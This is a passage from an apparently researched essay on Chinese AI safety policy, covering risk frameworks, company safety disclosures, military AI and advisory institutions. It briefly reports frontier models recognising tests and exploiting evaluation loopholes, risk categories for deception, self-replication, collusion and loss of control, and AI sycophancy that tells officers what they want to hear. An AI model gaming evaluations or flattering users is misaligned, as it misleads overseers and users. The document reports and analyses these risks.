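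The laboratory published its first results in the same month. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers seven areas of risk: hacking, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion, AI research without human control, deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the green zone for self-replication and deception, although some reasoning models were in the yellow zone. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion because they were good at changing people's minds. The testers said they couldn't rule out the yellow zone for most models on biological and chemical risks without more detailed study.

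The finding that no model crossed a red line is less reassuring than it may sound. Companies had released the models, some of them for anyone to download, before the laboratory concluded that most belonged in the yellow zone for persuasion. Its framework recommends controlled deployment in that zone, but the laboratory has no power over other developers. Its tests also date from mid-2025, and models have improved greatly since then.

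A model can also behave differently when it recognizes a test. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a green result may mean only that the testers failed to trigger dangerous behavior.

Other Chinese researchers have found early signs of the problems the framework describes. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that a Shanghai safety laboratory with ties to Fudan University tested five leading open models and found that the basic ingredients of losing human control were already present and measurable. This is the kind of warning a yellow line is meant to catch, though it is not an actual loss of control.

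### What Chinese companies promised

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Each was to explain what level of risk it considered intolerable and hold back any model it could not keep below that level. SCSP notes that Zhipu, a Tsinghua spinoff now known abroad as Z.AI, was the only Chinese signatory at the start. A few others joined later. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments by the second half of 2025, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy too.

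More of the industry signed the domestic pledge of December 2024, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Zhipu. The AI Industry Alliance of China coordinated it. DeepSeek did not sign a second round of commitments in 2025. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that in 2026, 13 companies signed further commitments covering AI agents. These pledges have no penalty for companies that ignore them, and signatories rarely published enough for outsiders to check whether they had complied.

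DeepSeek is the best example of the difficulty. SCSP writes that the company reportedly tests its models for frontier risks but does not publish the results. If so, its engineers may know a good deal about their models' dangers, but researchers at other companies, in China and abroad, can't learn from the tests or point out mistakes in them.

### What they disclosed in 2026

SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. The companies had published safety test results for 3.6% of them, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

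| Safety disclosure | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Results for the specific model, at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Results for the specific model, after launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| Some disclosure, but no result for the specific model | 13 | 1.5% |
| None found | 813 | 94.9% |

Most of the 31 results behind the 3.6 percent figure came out after the models did, although Thorbecke describes it as the share of releases "accompanied by" a safety report. Later results are less useful, especially for a model that people have already downloaded. Each release also counts equally toward the percentage. A company may publish one large model and many smaller versions that pose little danger, so the share for the most capable models could be higher. SemiAnalysis also acknowledges that companies may have run tests that they kept private.

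Several large companies did more about AI risk in the autumn of 2026. Tencent published an 81-page system card for its Hy4 model, describing the model's abilities and risks. Thorbecke writes that Tencent was the first major Chinese developer to include independent evaluations of frontier risks. DeepSeek commissioned an outside organization to assess whether V4 Pro could escape human control. Moonshot weakened the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba added safeguards to its latest flagship model and kept the more powerful version closed. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, set up a safety department, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

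*Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026) reports that Tencent also limited the cybersecurity material in Hy4's training data to make the model less useful for attacks. For open models, this is one of the more durable protections. Anyone who downloads a model can retrain it to ignore its safety training, and Tse and colleagues cite research in which as few as ten unrelated examples undid leading methods for making a model "forget" dangerous knowledge. Teaching a model something it never learned is much harder, although a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt or through a search tool.

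The system card for Hy4 may have been slightly late by SemiAnalysis's standard. Tencent (2026) announced the model on November 4 and said the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the system cards would follow "in the coming days". Whether the card arrived before launch depends on whether the launch was the announcement or the day people could download the model.

Zhipu made the most interesting change, because it altered the release itself. It warned that people could use GLM-5.3 for harm as well as good, so it first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings. It then widened access, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. In November 2026, three Zhipu employees and five people from Concordia turned this approach into general guidance. Under their framework (Tse et al.), developers can release green-zone models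 openly, should release yellow-zone models in stages or to selected users, and should withhold red-zone models.

They also argue that the limits for open models should be stricter. A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch for abuse, block users and fix mistakes, but it can do none of this once people have downloaded the weights. So testers should judge an open model by the worst a skilled, well-funded team could make it do after retraining it. They add a fourth factor, society's ability to cope. If hospitals and banks have good defenses against hacking, a given model does less harm, and openness can help them build those defenses.

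Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of the framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse, and they say they will add it if the evidence changes. The decision is defensible, but it leaves a gap because nobody can switch off every copy of a downloaded model that turns out to have dangerous goals. The framework is also guidance for developers in general, so it does not by itself meet Zhipu's promise in Seoul to set limits for its own models.

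### How do American companies compare?

American developers do better by most of these measures. Nine of the 16 original Seoul signatories were American, and most of the leading ones published frameworks, but the quality was poor. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the frameworks of 12 companies, none of them Chinese, on 65 criteria, and the scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. One framework scored zero for finding unknown risks because it described no open-ended search for new dangers before release, either by the company's staff or by outsiders.

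OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually publish safety results when they launch a major model, while Chinese companies did so for nine releases in nearly six years. But in 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available weeks before publishing its model card, and xAI launched Grok 4 without one. OpenAI's GPT-4 report described outside testing for dangerous autonomy in March 2023, more than three and a half years before Tencent published its card for Hy4.

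| Measure | Chinese companies | American companies |
|---|---|---|
| Original Seoul signatories | 1 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Own framework after Seoul | None by the second half of 2025 | Most leading companies, with low grades |
| Safety results at launch | 1.1% of releases to September 2026 | Usual for major models, with lapses |
| Outside tests for frontier risks | Tencent first to publish them, in 2026 | Published since 2023 |

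The amount a company publishes about safety is an imperfect measure of how safe its models are, since it can write a long report about a dangerous model. Testing every company's models in the same way would be fairer, and Concordia began to do this in 2025 with a platform that covers 15 developers from China, the United States and elsewhere. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* lists the platform's four subjects as hacking, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. In May 2026 Concordia reported that protections against misuse were improving across the industry, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk scores had risen several-fold. Developers in both countries therefore seem to be weak at guarding against loss of control. But equal test results would not mean equal risk, because Anthropic can still change or withdraw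 its closed models after release, while Zhipu can't recall GLM-5.3.

### Are the best-known voices typical?

Foreigners looking for Chinese scientists with fears about AI will find the ones who voice them. The essay on Huang, Zhou and Zhang Bo focuses on them partly because they are among the most vocal. Most of the students surveyed in Beijing did not share their fears. Developers may be more concerned with following regulations. SCSP argues that Chinese companies worry most about breaking the rules on politically sensitive content, and Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) describes Chinese laboratories as treating safety mainly as compliance.

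Huang and Zhou lead the laboratories at the center of AI research in Beijing and Shanghai. Twenty-eight research groups now publish regularly on frontier safety, and company founders have joined the discussion. Thorbecke reports that Tang Jie of Zhipu recently said AI able to improve itself would require international cooperation to keep the whole world safe.

This evidence shows that serious concern about AI risk is respectable in Chinese science, but not how common it is. Researchers who think the danger is exaggerated have little reason to give speeches about it, so they would not appear in these counts.

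### Is the talk meant for foreigners?

Some Americans suspect that Chinese warnings about AI are insincere. Thomas Mahnken, a defense analyst, told a congressional hearing in 2025 that he suspected there was "no parallel conversation" about AI's risks in China. If so, the warnings might serve to make China look responsible, or to encourage Americans to slow down while Chinese companies catch up. Some Chinese institutions do have an obvious diplomatic use. The China AI Safety and Development Association describes itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

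Most of the three scientists' remarks were in Chinese, on Chinese platforms or to audiences in China, and nobody promoted them in English, which the essay argues would be strange for a campaign to deceive foreigners. It says the remarks have mainly influenced Chinese listeners, for whom the three are some of the most authoritative voices on what AI may do to society. The essay accepts a milder version of the charge, that some experts speak about safety mainly to join a global class of farsighted thinkers. It considers this more likely when someone's interest is recent and shallow, which is a poor description of Huang and Zhang Bo, who both raised the subject before it was fashionable.

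China's foreign ministry dismissed the American calls for a slowdown in September 2026 as "fearmongering", SCSP reports. That would also be an odd response if Beijing wanted to use its scientists' fears to slow American companies down.

When a company weakens its model's hacking skills or delays a release, it gives up something customers want, so the action is harder to explain as a performance. But the company may have other reasons. Alibaba can earn more from a powerful model by keeping it closed, and a developer may be responding to pressure from regulators whose motives are also unclear. One contributor to DigiChina's forum on the 2026 World AI Conference could not tell whether talk of restricting foreign access to Chinese models came from worry about alignment or from fear of losing technology. Zhipu's handling of GLM-5.3 is the clearest evidence of real caution, because the company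 gave misuse as its reason and eventually published the weights. A firm that only wanted to protect its technology would not have published them.

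## What do they think of military uses of AI?

In the 2019 survey of conference authors, researchers who had studied in China opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, as did every other group the survey compared. They were more tolerant of surveillance and less enthusiastic about military logistics than American-educated researchers were. But most of those who had studied in China probably worked elsewhere.

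Experts in China who write about military AI worry mainly that it will not work as intended, or that it could start or widen a war. Many civilian universities have links to the military, and a researcher who objects to weapons work is much less free to protest than Google's employees were in 2018.

### Weapons, surveillance and logistics

The survey asked about work on lethal autonomous weapons, surveillance technology for intelligence agencies, and algorithms that help a military store and transport its supplies. Each respondent saw two of the three, chosen at random, and answered on a scale from -2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support). The averages below come from *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, and the confidence intervals are calculated from its standard errors.

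| Type of work | All respondents | First degree in China | First degree in the US | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | -1.30 | -0.89 | -1.24 | 0.35 (-0.10 to 0.80) |
| Surveillance | -0.27 | 0.21 | -0.34 | 0.55 (0.07 to 1.03) |
| Military logistics | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.77 | -0.39 (-0.75 to -0.03) |

The 41 Chinese-educated respondents' average answer on weapons was close to "somewhat oppose". They seem a little less opposed than the Americans, but the difference is only 1.5 times its standard error, so chance could easily explain it. Even the upper end of the likely range for their average is about -0.5, which is still on the "oppose" side of the scale, so their opposition on average is not in doubt.

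The gap on surveillance is harder to attribute to chance, because it is more than twice its standard error. Chinese-educated respondents also put less importance on stopping AI surveillance from violating privacy and civil liberties, rating it 2.10 out of 3 on average, compared with 2.50 for the American-educated. Still, their average of 0.21 on the military question is close to neutral, so as a group they were not keen on surveillance.

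Surprisingly, the American-educated group was more supportive of using AI for logistics. That gap is also about twice its standard error, but neither it nor the surveillance gap would pass the stricter test that statisticians often use when a survey compares several questions.

In a separate question, which may be the most relevant to international agreements, respondents rated how important it was to develop treaties against the misuse of lethal autonomous weapons. Both groups thought such treaties mattered. The average rating was 2.57 out of 3 among the Chinese-educated and 2.41 among the American-educated, a difference well within sampling error.

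### Whose military were they judging?

The questionnaire asked respondents about the researchers and military of the country they worked in. A Peking University graduate working in California was therefore asked about researchers in the US building weapons for the US military. Few respondents were known to live in China, so the results provide very little evidence about how researchers feel about working for China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

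The survey didn't ask respondents for their reasons. Loyalty could explain the lower support for logistics uses, since someone with family in Nanjing might well dislike helping American forces, even with their supply chains. But it doesn't explain why the same group was more tolerant of surveillance by what were, for many of them, American intelligence agencies, especially as American investigators were already pursuing scholars of Chinese heritage in 2019. Perhaps people who grew up in China were more used to state surveillance and found it less objectionable.

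Respondents working in the United States or China rated how much they would trust one of the two countries' militaries to shape advanced AI in the public interest, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal).

| Trust in | First degree in China | First degree in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese military | 1.01 | 0.27 |
| US military | 0.56 | 0.92 |

Neither group trusted either military much. Each rated its home country's military at about 1, which meant "not too much trust", and the other country's lower. Each average is based on between 15 and 24 people. The gap between the two groups in trust in the Chinese military is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap for the US military could easily be. At least 21 of the 31 answers from Chinese-educated respondents came from people working in the United States.

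In a 2018 poll, US adults gave the US military a score of 1.56, about twice the 0.73 it received from AI researchers working in the country. American researchers' views of the military were closer to those of their Chinese-educated colleagues than to those of the American public.

### Zeng Yi's case for human control

Zeng Yi, who warned the UN Security Council about extinction in July 2023, spent more of that speech on weapons. The text, *AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023), argues that today's AI systems process information without understanding it and so can't be responsible for decisions, and that AI should therefore never directly make a decision that leads to someone's death.

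Zeng wanted "sufficient, effective and responsible" human control over every weapon that uses AI. He gave the example of cognitive overload, where a system gives its operator more information than anyone can absorb, and the operator may approve every strike without really judging any of them. He also urged governments to stop AI weapons from spreading and to keep AI out of diplomatic negotiations. He said people should always make the final decision on using nuclear weapons. The American and Chinese presidents affirmed the same principle sixteen months later.

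These demands are serious but fall short of a ban. A drone that finds its own targets could meet them if it waits for a person to approve each shot and that person has the time and information to refuse. Zeng noted that countries had not agreed on lethal autonomous weapons. He didn't criticize any country's program or ask scientists to stay away from military projects.

Zeng's position was also politically safe. *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, published the speech the next day, and Chinese officials use similar language. One official, Jiang, said that AI weapons should always operate under human control and warned of a future like *The Terminator*, according to The Truth International's *Beijing raises ethical concerns over battlefield algorithms*. Zeng may sincerely hold his views, but he may have been free to express them only because the government found them acceptable.

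### How intelligentization became official policy

Chinese military doctrine divides modernization into three overlapping phases. Mechanization means adding modern vehicles and machinery, informatization means connecting forces through networks and data, and intelligentization means using AI and related technologies. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) describes how intelligentization became policy. Xi told the PLA to speed it up in a 2017 speech to the Party Congress. The 2019 defense white paper also discussed it, and the 2021 five-year plan directed the military to develop all three together.

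Liu Guozhi, a lieutenant general formerly on the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors. The idea is that a country behind in older weapons can gain ground when the technology changes. But the PLA has never published official guidance on how it would fight an intelligentized war, and Bresnick thinks its definitions are deliberately vague.

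The policy has grown stronger since. A parade in September 2025 featured underwater drones and autonomous combat aircraft designed to fly with piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. In July 2026 Xi called for wider military use of autonomous technology and AI. That October PLA Daily, the military's official newspaper, published *把握军事智能化发展时与势* (2026), an article on the timing and momentum of intelligentization. It opened with Friedrich Engels's remark that new military technology changes how armies fight, often against their commanders' wishes.

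A Chinese scientist who publicly argued that the military should not use AI would be opposing a policy closely associated with Xi. Many people in China argue that the military should use AI carefully, which is a much safer position to take.

### What Chinese military writers worry about

Bresnick read 130 articles on military AI from Chinese journals published between 2020 and 2022 and looked most closely at the 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of these, people in the defense industry wrote 16, and academics at civilian universities wrote 12.

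Many of the writers distrusted the technology. Commanders can't see why a neural network recommends something, so they may reject good advice or follow bad advice. Some writers warned that AI can't reliably distinguish soldiers from civilians, and others that an enemy could tamper with its data. Unlike the US military, the PLA hasn't fought a war in more than four decades, so it has little combat data for training its systems, and exercises are a poor substitute. Experts at a naval academy complained that some military data existed only on paper.

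The most alarming scenarios involve escalation. A system that misreads a radar signal might report an attack that isn't happening, and if machines on both sides respond within seconds, officers may have no time to discover the mistake. A cyberattack could make this worse, because neither side could be sure its own systems still worked properly. Some writers warned that an unexplained error would be especially dangerous in nuclear command and early warning. Most of the writers Bresnick cites thought emerging technologies could encourage preemptive strikes and arms races.

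Yet they generally wanted China to develop the technology. Most believed the United States was ahead, and they saw AI as the PLA's best chance of winning a future war. Their doubts were mainly about weapons not working as intended, so better engineering could remove many of those doubts. By contrast, someone who believes that a machine should never decide to kill would object even to an autonomous weapon that worked perfectly.

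Bresnick's sample can't show how common these doubts are. He chose the 59 articles because they discussed obstacles, and his search terms included "nuclear weapons", "deterrence" and "strategic stability", which would tend to find writers interested in escalation. He also treated some recommendations as veiled criticism, since openly criticizing the PLA can damage a career. That is reasonable, but it means some of the doubts are his interpretation. In the sample's favor, the writers were addressing other Chinese specialists, not foreigners.

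In June 2026 PLA Daily gave a similar warning about AI sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, calling it a "severe threat" to the military (Liu 2026, *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*). An officer who already suspects an enemy is about to attack might ask such a model for an assessment and receive only the evidence that supports the suspicion. PLA Daily said this would make miscalculation and collateral damage more likely.

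### Does the commander really decide?

PLA Daily often promises that a human commander will have the final say. *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) searched more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles for this claim and found it in 45 from 2018 and 153 from 2025.

The increase came largely from the newspaper writing much more about AI. Articles mentioning AI rose from 967 to 2,513, while the share containing the promise rose only from about 5 to 6 percent. The number of articles linking AI to command roughly tripled, and the number containing the promise grew slightly faster. The count does show that the newspaper has not dropped the principle as its enthusiasm for AI has grown. Lim cautions that an official newspaper can't reveal what officers privately believe.

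Lim doubts that the promise will hold. In January 2026 China announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two top military leaders with substantial operational experience. Lim argues that Xi distrusts his commanders and hopes that machines can make up for them. If so, the people who are supposed to overrule a faulty system may lack the experience to recognize its faults. This is Lim's interpretation of a secretive leadership, and corruption or factional struggle could explain the purges instead.

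Some senior officers also seem ready to give machines a larger role. Zhu Xiaoqian, a major general who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, wrote in 2026 that algorithms should produce optimal plans and AI should automate decisions in real time, according to *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах* (Сизов, 2026). Another article in the same journal proposed a smaller role for algorithms, helping commanders process information and draw up plans. The PLA's stated principle allows both, since an officer can approve a machine's plan without time to examine it.

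### How military work reaches civilian laboratories

Much of this technology comes from outside the armed forces. Under a policy called military-civil fusion, the government encourages civilian companies and universities to work for the PLA. Some universities have long done so. The best known are the "Seven Sons of National Defense", which include Beihang University and Northwestern Polytechnical University. Others are general universities with a few defense laboratories. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, keeps a database of institutions with defense or security links. According to ASPI's *The 2025 expansion*, the existing database includes nearly 100 civilian universities and 50 PLA institutions.

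A university's presence in the database doesn't mean any particular professor there works on weapons. For example, the 2025 update added detailed profiles of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where Zeng was a professor when he addressed the Security Council. The academy was also the most common affiliation among DeepSeek's authors. Some of its scientists are involved with the military, though most may not be.

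Chinese military units often find suppliers by publishing requests for proposals, on which companies and universities bid. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 requests from 2023 and 2024 that involved AI. Units wanted software to support command decisions, detect ships and submarines, and create and spot deepfakes. One unit asked for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, so they were probably for experiments and prototypes. The collection contains no classified requests and none for major weapons.

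*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), from the same group, used 2,857 award notices from the same two years to study who won the contracts. Traditional defense companies won the most, but newer suppliers and research institutions also played a significant part. Of the 1,560 organizations that won at least one contract, 338 were repeat winners, according to Army Recognition's *How Civilian Tech Is Powering China's Army to Rival the US*. Nearly four in five won only once, which suggests that brief contact with the military is much more common than a lasting relationship.

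Shanghai Jiao Tong University, one of China's leading universities, won 14 of the public contracts. OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* lists projects on tracking fast-moving targets, designing underwater drones and helping drone swarms respond to changes in radio frequencies. A researcher in computer vision or robotics could move between these projects and civilian work without learning many new methods.

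Scientists can also help the military without signing a defense contract. Probasco and her colleagues found evidence that the PLA uses Chinese large language models. If a company publishes its models, an engineer there who refuses every defense contract still can't stop a military unit from downloading them.

### Can a researcher refuse?

The most famous refusal by AI researchers to do military work took place in the United States. In 2018 Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used computer vision to support military operations. More than 3,000 employees signed a petition against it, and Google decided not to renew the contract. A year later, 59 percent of the researchers in the conference survey supported that decision and 9 percent opposed it.

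Of the researchers asked what they would do if their own organization decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, 45 percent said they would sign a petition, and 31 percent said they would resign or threaten to. Resigning is harder than saying so in a questionnaire, so fewer might actually do it. The published results don't separate these answers by country, so they don't show whether Chinese-educated researchers were equally willing.

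The evidence on whether researchers in China can decline military work is indirect. The bidding system suggests that institutions have some choice, since the PLA would not need to advertise for new suppliers if it could assign them the work. A senior professor with plenty of civilian funding can probably choose other projects without explaining why. A doctoral student whose supervisor has won a military contract has fewer options, and so does a researcher at a university built around defense research.

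If writing frankly about the PLA's technical weaknesses can hurt a career, a petition against working for the PLA would surely be more dangerous. Bresnick notes that experts may censor themselves as the political system tightens, and that the state can remove publications entirely. The atmosphere may also be getting worse. *Major Expansion*, an April 2026 ASPI newsletter, describes an apparent "quiet purge" in the upper ranks of Chinese science, although the reasons may have nothing to do with military research. Outsiders can therefore infer very little from the lack of public protest about how many researchers object in private.

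American companies have meanwhile moved closer to the military. Maven continued after Google left, and the Pentagon's Maven Smart System now helps commanders make decisions. Сизов reports that the United States also used AI to help plan its air campaign against Iran. In February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons, and that July the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

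Refusing the military's demands has become riskier for companies in the United States too. In early 2026 Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk. But Anthropic could explain its position in public and challenge the government in court, and it is hard to imagine a company in Beijing doing either.

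China-origin researchers in America have the same legal right to speak as their colleagues, but many risk more by using it. An engineer on a temporary work visa who resigns over a weapons project has to find a new sponsor quickly or leave the country. An engineer from China who campaigns against American military AI may also worry that people will question their loyalty.

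## How much influence do these researchers have in Beijing?

Chinese scientists can rarely oppose their government in public, so most of their influence comes from advising it. Those who worry about catastrophic AI risk have good access to officials, and language like theirs now appears in Xi's speeches and in national guidance. There is much less evidence that they have persuaded Beijing to give up anything it wanted. The bodies in charge of security, industry and the internet write the rules, and they have other priorities.

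### How scientists reach officials

Researchers influence policy most directly by sitting on advisory bodies. Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua, advises the State Council, China's cabinet. He also chaired an expert committee for the science ministry that published ethical norms in 2021, which call for AI to remain under human control at all times. Zeng Yi sits on the same committee. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes academics as some of the main people who carry policy ideas to China's leaders. But university presidents are generally Party officials, so scientists who advise the government usually also depend on it.

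A few scientists speak to the top leadership in person. The Politburo, the Party's two dozen or so most senior officials, holds regular study sessions where an expert often lectures and Xi then gives his own views. Zheng Nanning lectured at its second session on AI, in April 2025. According to Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025), the official summary mentioned "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. It also called for officials to mobilize resources nationwide, rely on China's own technology and put practical applications first. Outsiders see only the summary, so they can't tell whether the warning came from Zheng or from the officials who prepared Xi's remarks.

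Experts have more influence over technical standards, because officials need engineers to work out the details. Sheehan and Singer treat the 2025 version of the national AI safety framework as a statement of how China's technical experts and policy advisers understand the risks. Experts also write reports for official forums. Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University led one for the World Internet Conference, which China's internet regulator organizes. According to Concordia AI, about 40 Chinese and foreign experts contributed to the report, which proposed managing frontier risks through the United Nations.

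The state-backed laboratories Shanghai AI Laboratory, BAAI and CAICT (a research institute under the industry ministry) also supply evidence by testing models. Singer and colleagues found that the tests check for problems ranging from damaging China's image to helping users make dangerous chemicals, and that their quality is sometimes unclear.

Company founders also have access to China's leaders. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had met both Premier Li Qiang and Xi within weeks of the company's breakthrough in January 2025. Academics may still have more influence than executives, as Sheehan argued in 2024, but leaders can easily find people to tell them about AI's economic promise.

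### When do experts move a government?

The American political scientist Peter Haas developed the idea of an epistemic community in a 1992 article. He defined it as a network of professionals with recognized expertise who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy goal.

Haas argued that such a group gains influence when leaders face a problem they don't understand, often after a shock, and turn to experts to explain it. The influence lasts if members then get positions inside the government. His best-known case is pollution in the Mediterranean, where countries tended to support stronger controls once marine scientists and ecologists had gained authority in their environmental agencies.

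Chinese scientists who fear loss of control meet some of these conditions. Leaders find AI hard to understand, and the scientists share beliefs and goals with Western colleagues and have signed joint statements with them. But other Chinese scientists disagree. Zhu Songchun sees more danger in falling behind, and Ma Yi doubts that current systems are intelligent enough to be a threat, so a leader who prefers faster development can find a distinguished scientist who agrees.

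Government positions are these researchers' weakest source of influence. They sit on committees and run laboratories, but they don't run the ministries that license products, punish companies or set budgets. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is their most successful attempt so far to build an institution of their own.

### How a few experts built CnAISDA

Singer and colleagues reconstructed the association's history from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and Party documents. They identify four notable figures who helped build it. Three were scholars already known for warning about AI: Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. The fourth was Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who leads the Tsinghua center that holds talks with Brookings. She became the association's public champion, though its website doesn't mention her.

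Foreign contacts helped these researchers in two ways. They made AI safety a respectable subject, because Chinese scientists who signed international statements and contributed to the International AI Safety Report were working alongside some of the most eminent people in their field. They also let experts argue for a Chinese AI safety institute as a matter of national standing as well as safety. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first government institutes at the November 2023 Bletchley summit, which China attended. Other governments soon followed, and China had nobody to send when these institutes met.

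The American physicist Max Tegmark raised the idea at a BAAI conference in June 2024, and several Chinese panelists welcomed it. The following month, the Party's leadership called for a system to oversee AI safety. Several groups then competed for the role. New institutes appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, and some websites claimed to represent a national body that did not yet exist. In September, Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations with a name very close to the one the association eventually took.

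The government avoided choosing one institution over the others. CnAISDA, which debuted in February 2025 at an event alongside the Paris AI summit, is a coalition that includes Tsinghua, BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. It also includes CCID, a research center under the industry ministry with little background in AI safety. Singer and colleagues suggest that CCID may be there to provide administrative support or to represent development interests.

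"Safety" comes before "development" in the network's English name, but after it in the Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络. Singer and colleagues think the difference may be deliberate, to emphasize safety to foreigners and development at home.

### What the association can and can't do

CnAISDA can represent Chinese experts internationally, give foreign institutes a single point of contact, and advise the government. The document it presented in Paris was quite bold, calling for scientific agreement on red lines and early-warning thresholds for systems that could cause a catastrophe or threaten human existence.

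But CnAISDA doesn't test models itself, and when Singer and colleagues wrote about it in June 2025, it had no apparent staff or budget of its own. The British institute, by comparison, started with £50 million a year (about $68 million) and more than 100 full-time employees. CnAISDA's website was only in English, which is strange for a body meant to influence Chinese companies. Fu said the association had government support, but it was not clear from which part of the government.

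Singer and colleagues believe the founders' concern is genuine, but they think Beijing backed the association mainly to gain a place in international discussions. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) similarly interpreted the launch as a bid to join discussions from which China had been left out. The association therefore shows that scientists can get a new institution approved when it serves the government's diplomatic aims and costs almost nothing, but it is weak evidence that they could win approval for a rule that Chinese companies dislike.

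The timing was also unlucky, because the Trump administration had lost interest in AI safety by the Paris summit. The United States has since put BAAI, one of the association's main members, on a trade blacklist, which makes contact with it harder.

Singer and colleagues suggested watching the World AI Conference in July 2025 for signs that CnAISDA had influence in China. Official concern about frontier AI has grown since then, but it is hard to trace any particular decision to the association. There is little public record of work under its own name, and its members have done the more visible work, such as Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk tests. AI Frontiers also lists limited resources among the association's problems. CnAISDA looks more like a way for several institutions to present themselves jointly than a future regulator.

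### The ministries that decide

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet and leads on AI rules. The industry ministry guides the alliance that organized the companies' 2024 safety pledge, and the state planning agency has recently become more involved. In a 2024 interview with China Media Project, one specialist said that leaders used to treat AI governance as a matter of managing public opinion, which they could leave to the CAC, but now saw it as a matter of national power. The shift brings AI safety to the attention of more senior officials, but also involves agencies with little interest in the scientists' concerns.

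SCSP makes the strongest case that the scientists have less influence than they seem to, arguing that the security and industry ministries outrank them. It sees the Chinese debate as one between speed and control, mainly the Party's control over information, data and technology.

The Ministry of State Security is China's main civilian intelligence agency and also does counterintelligence work. China Leadership Monitor calls it a critical actor in carrying out Xi's security policy, with "political security" among its prominent tasks. On September 13, 2026, Caixin republished an essay on AI by the minister, Chen Yixin, from the magazine 中国网信. The essay's title translates roughly as "Build a strong security barrier for AI and promote its sound and orderly development".

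Chen began with Xi's guidance. His first point was that AI is a strategic technology that China must build into its national plans. His second was that innovation is the main driving force and security is the baseline, in Cowhig's translation, *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026). Chen then listed six risks, which the Chinese finance site JRJ summarized.

| Chen's heading | His main examples |
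|---|---|
| Political security | Hostile forces using fake videos and automated accounts to spread rumors |
| Cyberattacks | American models such as Claude Mythos that can find software flaws in bulk |
| Spying and leaks | Foreign agencies collecting data, and Chinese users entering secrets into foreign AI products |
| Unequal development | Countries using blacklists and export controls to hold others back |
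| Social governance | Biased or opaque algorithms, unclear responsibility for automated decisions, outdated laws |
| Military conflict | AI used to find targets and support decisions in the US and Israeli conflict with Iran |

Loss of control is not one of the six headings. English speakers would call almost all of the risks listed "security" risks, since five of the six involve an adversary, whether a propagandist, a hacker, a spy, a foreign government or an army. Only the section on social governance is mainly about AI systems causing harm without an adversary, and its examples are bias and accountability, not machines that resist human control.

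The essay is good evidence of what Chen's ministry cares about, but weaker evidence of how the whole government ranks the risks, because the head of an intelligence agency could be expected to stress enemies and political stability. Chen has some common ground with the scientists, who also worry about automated hacking. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) led with the political danger Chen described, while China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), written for foreign readers, emphasized his point that technology was outpacing the law.

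### What the national framework contains

The day after Caixin republished Chen's essay, China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released the third version of the national AI safety framework. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the committee drafted it under the CAC's guidance with two named research and technical centers and other, unnamed research institutes and companies. The unnamed participants may well have included members of CnAISDA.

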